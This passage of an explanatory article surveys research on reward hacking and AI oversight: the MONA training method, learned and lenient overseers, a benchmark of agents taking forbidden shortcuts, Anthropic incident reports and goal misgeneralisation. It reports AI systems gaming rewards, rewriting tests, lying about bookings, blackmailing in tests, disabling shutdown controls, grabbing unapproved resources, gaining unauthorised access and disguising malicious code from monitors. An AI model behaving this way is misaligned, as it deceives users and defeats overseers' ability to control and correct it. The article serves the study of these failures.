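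A related check showed that ordinary training used both routes. Early on, its success depended largely on habits that the fixed model shared, so the fixed model could also respond to the hidden information. Later, the agent's own decisions outperformed the fixed model's by a wider margin because its two steps had become coordinated.

The overseer should therefore judge whether an action looks like a good idea, and not reward it for how things turn out. The researchers describe six ways of forming approval, from safest to least safe:

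| How the overseer forms the approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | rules out good plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | the agent can still mislead the overseer about its usefulness |
| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | the forecaster may foresee a hack's high reward without mentioning the hack |
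| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | the agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the reward | rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the reward | the same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. In the loan task, a prediction market would be risky because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it existed.

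This restriction means that MONA can't use step-by-step ratings produced automatically by running many attempts to the end and crediting the steps that led to success. It also conflicts with a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers simulated outcomes before they rate a reply. Seeing outcomes may help an overseer recognise a misleading reply, but ratings based on them also reward actions that set up a misleading outcome.

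### Learning the approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test what happens when a learned overseer replaces the exact one. Heath took the starting figures from the original team's released data on neural networks trained with a standard algorithm, so they are not an independent repetition of the training. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

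For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but did what the designer intended in only 11.9% of episodes. In nearly all the rest, it failed at the task.

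Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate is little evidence of safety. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is intended for hacks that nobody can recognise.

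### What an agent loses

If the overseer's approval exactly forecasts the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA loses no performance. Choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and forecast at every step then gives the best policy overall. If the forecast is what an expert would go on to earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert, whereas an agent that only imitated the expert could at best equal them. These mathematical results assume that the reward measures what the designer wants. An overseer who could not have foreseen the value of AlphaGo's surprising move would not have approved it, so MONA would have had little chance of teaching it.

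A study by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, gives some idea of what later rewards teach language-model agents. They trained models on the final outcome of multi-step tasks, then compared a trained four-billion-parameter model's next action with the original model's in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game called FrozenLake.

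The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of FrozenLake situations. It also completed more of these tasks (38.5% against 22.9% in coding, and 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake). During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097.

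If this pattern is general, removing later rewards would put recovery from errors most at risk, because the overseer would have to recognise a good recovery without seeing whether it worked. But MONA might also prevent the decline in the quality of single steps seen in ordinary training, because it trains each step on its own score. That decline is dangerous when an agent can't undo its actions. Zhu and colleagues tried adding feedback on individual steps, though they did not test MONA. In FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, this feedback made agents more reliable when they had few steps to work with. In a tool-use task without exact values, methods with more detailed feedback did about as well as training on outcomes.

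### Hacks within a step

The coding experiment allowed a hack that MONA does not prevent, because it takes one step and earns the reward immediately. The model can see the tests when it writes its program, so it can list the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long code reduced the reward for such lists when the ten tests were all different, but that penalty was an ordinary correction to the reward and not part of MONA.

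An overseer who rates steps leniently creates similar opportunities. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) trained a model to decide access requests and cite the reasons for each decision. They could compute every minimal set of reasons that justified a decision, so they could measure exactly how faithful the model's reasons were. They then trained it with less exact checkers. With one that tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, the model learned to pad its answers. Its score from this checker reached 0.940, while its true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 new cases.

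Padding a list of reasons can raise a model's immediate reward, so short-sighted training would not discourage it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict how a run would go wrong by auditing the checker and doing a short pilot run beforehand. A designer who used MONA would need checks like these on the overseer.

User approval can have the same problem, and a shorter horizon would have done little to stop Williams and colleagues' chatbots from learning to manipulate users.

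### Whether current systems need it

When the team published MONA in 2025, they considered it "probably unnecessary" for existing systems and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expected developers to catch and correct most reward hacks before they did serious harm. They also described how relying on monitoring could fail. Suppose an agent trained to earn money starts sending phishing emails, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalize the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, it may learn to disguise the code. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because disguising code doesn't look useful to an overseer, even one who has never thought about disguises. The team therefore suggested using MONA earlier in cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

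The case for waiting has since weakened. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits now have more steps and are more complex. When developers block one way of cheating, agents often look for another, and no known remedy is robust to rapidly improving models. But the review also describes agents that write expected test answers directly into their programs, and MONA would not stop a hack that fits into one step. Some of the other incidents happened during evaluations, when a restriction on training can help only through behavior the model has already learned.

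The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a remedy for deception by agents that act in many steps, but the published tests on language models appear to go no further than Gemini 1.5 Flash and two steps per task. A coding agent today may issue hundreds of commands before anyone can tell whether its program works. To train it with MONA, developers would have to decide how many commands make up a step, then rate each step without using the final result. No published experiment appears to have measured how well an agent trained this way performs.

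## Do language-model agents follow the incentives of their training?

The incentive results behind these methods describe optimal policies, but a language-model agent is not optimal for any single objective. It first learns to continue text that people wrote, then goes through several more training stages with different aims. During reinforcement learning, it can learn only from actions it tries.

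An agent may leave a rewarded channel unused because it never tried that channel during training. Suppose a model tampers with its tests in one of every 10,000 attempts on average. In a training run of 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tampers and so is never rewarded for tampering.

An agent may also use a channel that its last objective doesn't reward. Gulf News, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, reports that Anthropic traces blackmail by its Claude models in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic believes it has removed the behaviour from newer models. Rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can also produce others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2025 on reward hacking in real coding environments. The model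 hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

### Useful shortcuts in seven work tasks

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko measured how often agents take a shortcut that helps them finish a task. They gave ten models seven tasks on a simulated work computer, each with an approved route and a shortcut that normally broke the rules. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service within its budget. The approved options are to scale the service down or request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include disabling a shutdown control and submitting a job under an account with higher privileges.

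The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, which the agent had to find among the computer's files and tools. A program then inspected the computer to establish what the agent had done, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The paper reports the effect of each condition as a difference in rates, and the counts in this table follow from those differences:

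| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Baseline, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and nothing carries over afterwards | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

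The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the conditions, so 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule. Raising the stakes made no difference. Blocking the approved route raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points, and making a permitted shortcut useless lowered it by 7.6 points.

The cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. According to the *Instrumental Choices* website, 37 cases came from the budget task and one came from the task about checking a financial ledger.

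When the approved route was open, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the shortcut could do little to raise that rate. The low rates of shortcut use in those conditions are therefore weak evidence that agents ignore incentives. The blocked condition is a better test because the approved route never led to success. An agent that cared only about finishing would always take the shortcut, but these agents declined it in 173 of 210 runs. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after scaling the service down and took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

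Declining the shortcut doesn't prove that a model was resisting its training incentives. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so GPT-5.5 may have been doing what its training rewarded. The benchmark contains no information about what reward each model was trained on.

#### Simple remedies

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then tried three changes: a general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and an official way to report an obstacle, which counted as completing the task. Each change reduced the number of shortcuts to 4 in 18 runs.

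The reminder worked about as well as the official report, although only the report changed what the agent could gain by behaving well. With 18 runs per condition, the experiment can't detect a modest difference between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped taking the shortcut, but Gemini 3 Flash still took it in at least a third of its runs under every remedy.

### Working around restrictions in real use

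The benchmark's most common pattern was an agent that tried the approved route first and took the shortcut after that route failed. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour outside simulations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw, submitting forms it should not have, getting round restrictions on data, and evading the limits of one of its own tools. Some cases involved real government websites, and Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the company calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

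These cases show that the behaviour occurs in real use, but they can't show how often it occurs or whether training rewarded it. Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic then simulated the worst incident. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

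These rates are far higher than those in *Instrumental Choices*, but the situations are hardly comparable. In the exercises, which ran without the usual safeguards, the model was told to attack a target and sometimes had no permitted solution. The newer models also acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The assessment does show that the rate can fall from one generation of models to the next, and that a low rate in office tasks is weak evidence of a low rate in harder cases.

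### Incentives in the task and incentives in the prompt

Zaman and colleagues, whose six models ranked so differently across settings, also varied how much the models could gain by manipulation. In a bargaining game, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. An agent that claims 20 against the other's 80 gets 20 tokens, but it would get 50 by claiming 80 too. The researchers counted a claim as a lie if it exceeded the agent's true value by more than 10%, and set the penalty for lying at 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250, the penalty always exceeded what an agent could gain by lying.

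Five of the models almost stopped lying at the highest penalty. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed. It was the only one that did not reason at length before answering, and Zaman and colleagues suspect that it never weighed the penalty against the gain. If so, it lied even though the penalty outweighed the gain, and an optimal policy would not do this.

Averaged over the six models, the response to the penalty was 0.250 in standardised units. The response was 0.181 in a committee task where a model's favoured candidate could win or lose. In the other four settings, the prompt only restated or emphasised an aim, and the response was between 0.010 and 0.079. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive stated in a prompt has no effect unless something in the task depends on it.

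That conclusion is too broad for one of the paper's settings, in which a model had to sort 20 emails and its instructions hinted that messages on a certain topic counted against its performance. Four models hardly responded to changes in this incentive's strength, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 scored 0.203 and 0.187, about as high as the average for the committee. According to the paper, the size of a response also isn't directly comparable across tasks, which weakens the contrast between the two groups.

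In the email task, permission affected the models' behavior more than stated rewards did. Models generally hid more messages as the instructions moved from forbidding manipulation to allowing it, although Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none under any instruction. This agrees with the Gemini experiment, where a reminder of the rules prevented most of the shortcuts.

None of these incentives changed a model's weights. The study shows that most of the models respond to the pay-offs of the game they are given, as a person reading its rules might, but it does not show whether they follow the incentives of their training.

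### Goals that outlast their training

Training can also produce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the objective in every training episode but departs from it elsewhere. In a new situation, the agent stays competent but pursues something its designers did not intend. The standard early example, from Langosco and colleagues in the early 2020s, used the platform game CoinRun. Agents earned their reward by reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the agents to prefer the coin.

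A recommender with no incentive to change its users could go wrong in the same way. If the posts that scored best in training also happened to make users angry, the recommender could learn to choose posts because they cause anger. It might keep doing so on a site where calmer posts would score better.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such goals from an agent's training history. They trained small networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested which goals each of 108 agents had learned by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first. The tests used 276 pairs of objects, many of which no agent had encountered in training.

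The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

#### Predicting the goal from the history

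Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with one value for each colour and shape. In its simplest form, an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the current goal to a fixed worth $v^*$ and shares the increase equally among its features:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

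Here $w$ lists the values of the features, and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The full method also accounts for features that a network learns faster than others or confuses with one another.

In this invented example, $v^*$ is 4 and an agent trains first on a red cross, then on a red ring:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Worth of a red cross | Worth of a red ring |
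|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The agent already values red when the second stage begins, so it needs to learn only a little about rings. It ends up preferring a red cross to a red ring, although its most recent training rewarded only red rings. The method's formula for choices gives it about a 73% chance of picking the cross.

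Brown and Young fitted the method to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse. The experiments used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent. Large language models go through more stages on far more varied tasks, and nobody knows whether a few numbers could summarise what they learn to value.

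The maze results nevertheless suggest how a restriction could fail. Suppose a company trains a recommender on real clicks and later switches to a frozen click model. The second objective doesn't reward changing users' opinions, but the recommender may keep favoring posts that do so because it learned to under the first. How much of this habit remains probably depends on whether it ever earns less reward than an alternative during the later training. The 108 maze agents never had to choose between the old goal and the new one during training. MONA's camera-blocking network lost its old habit because it kept returning to the situation where blocking the camera earned less approval than the alternative.

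### How far incentive analysis still applies

One could conclude that incentive analysis is of little use for language models, because their behaviour varies by model and task in ways that no diagram predicts, and some of it seems to come from text rather than reward. Anthropic looked for the cause of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, and found no single cause in its training process. The behaviour did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

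But when researchers have known the reward and trained on it for long enough, language models have often learned to use the channel it left open. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to lie about bookings, Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite their own tests, and the ordinary agent in *MONA*'s loan experiment learned to pass on applicants' nationality. None of these models was optimal for its objective, but the incentive still predicted how training would change their behavior.

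That push matters more as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. A model that tampers once in 10,000 attempts probably won't tamper in a run of 1,000, but in a run of a million it will tamper about a hundred times, and training will reinforce the tampering whenever it increases the model's reward. Anthropic also reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

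The analysis is therefore better at finding dangerous objectives than at certifying that agents are safe. If an objective rewards the use of a forbidden channel, a designer has good reason to expect the agent to use it as training continues. But an agent may use the channel even without that reward, because of something it learned earlier or generalised badly, and only tests of its behaviour can reveal this.

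### Testing a trained agent by intervention

A direct test changes only the forbidden variable and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes, as MONA's researchers did with nationality. Anthropic applied the same idea to its security incidents by restarting a model partway through the record of an incident, editing the evidence it saw and comparing what it did next. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop, so its stated belief doesn't explain its behaviour well. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often after researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

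Changing a variable's value shows only whether the agent responds to it. To test whether the agent influences the variable as a means to an end, researchers have to change what that influence achieves, as in Kenton and colleagues' mouse example. *Instrumental Choices* comes close to this test by comparing useful and useless shortcuts. Agents had permission to take the shortcut in both cases, but they took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it did not, so they mostly weren't taking it out of habit.

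The same plan could be used to test Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. In one set of conversations, only the assistant sees that the booking has failed. In a matching set, the user's screen also shows the error and the assistant knows this, so a false claim of success can no longer change what the user believes. If the assistant lied in 40 of 100 conversations in the first set and 5 of 100 in the second (invented figures), it would be lying mainly to create a false belief.

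If the two rates were equal, there would be several possible explanations. The assistant might not have noticed that the user could see the error, or it might have suspected a test and behaved well in both sets. *Instrumental Choices* found only 11 runs in which a model clearly showed that it suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so. The behaviour might also be too rare to appear. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but its true rate on those tasks could still be nearly 2%, and its rate on other tasks might be higher.

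Equal rates of lying could also hide a habit that the forbidden channel created. An assistant that learned to claim success because users believed the claim might keep making it to a user who can see the error. The test would then show no sign that the assistant was using the user's beliefs, although its training had rewarded it for doing so. To detect this, researchers would have to train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the channel open and one with it closed, and compare how often each lies.
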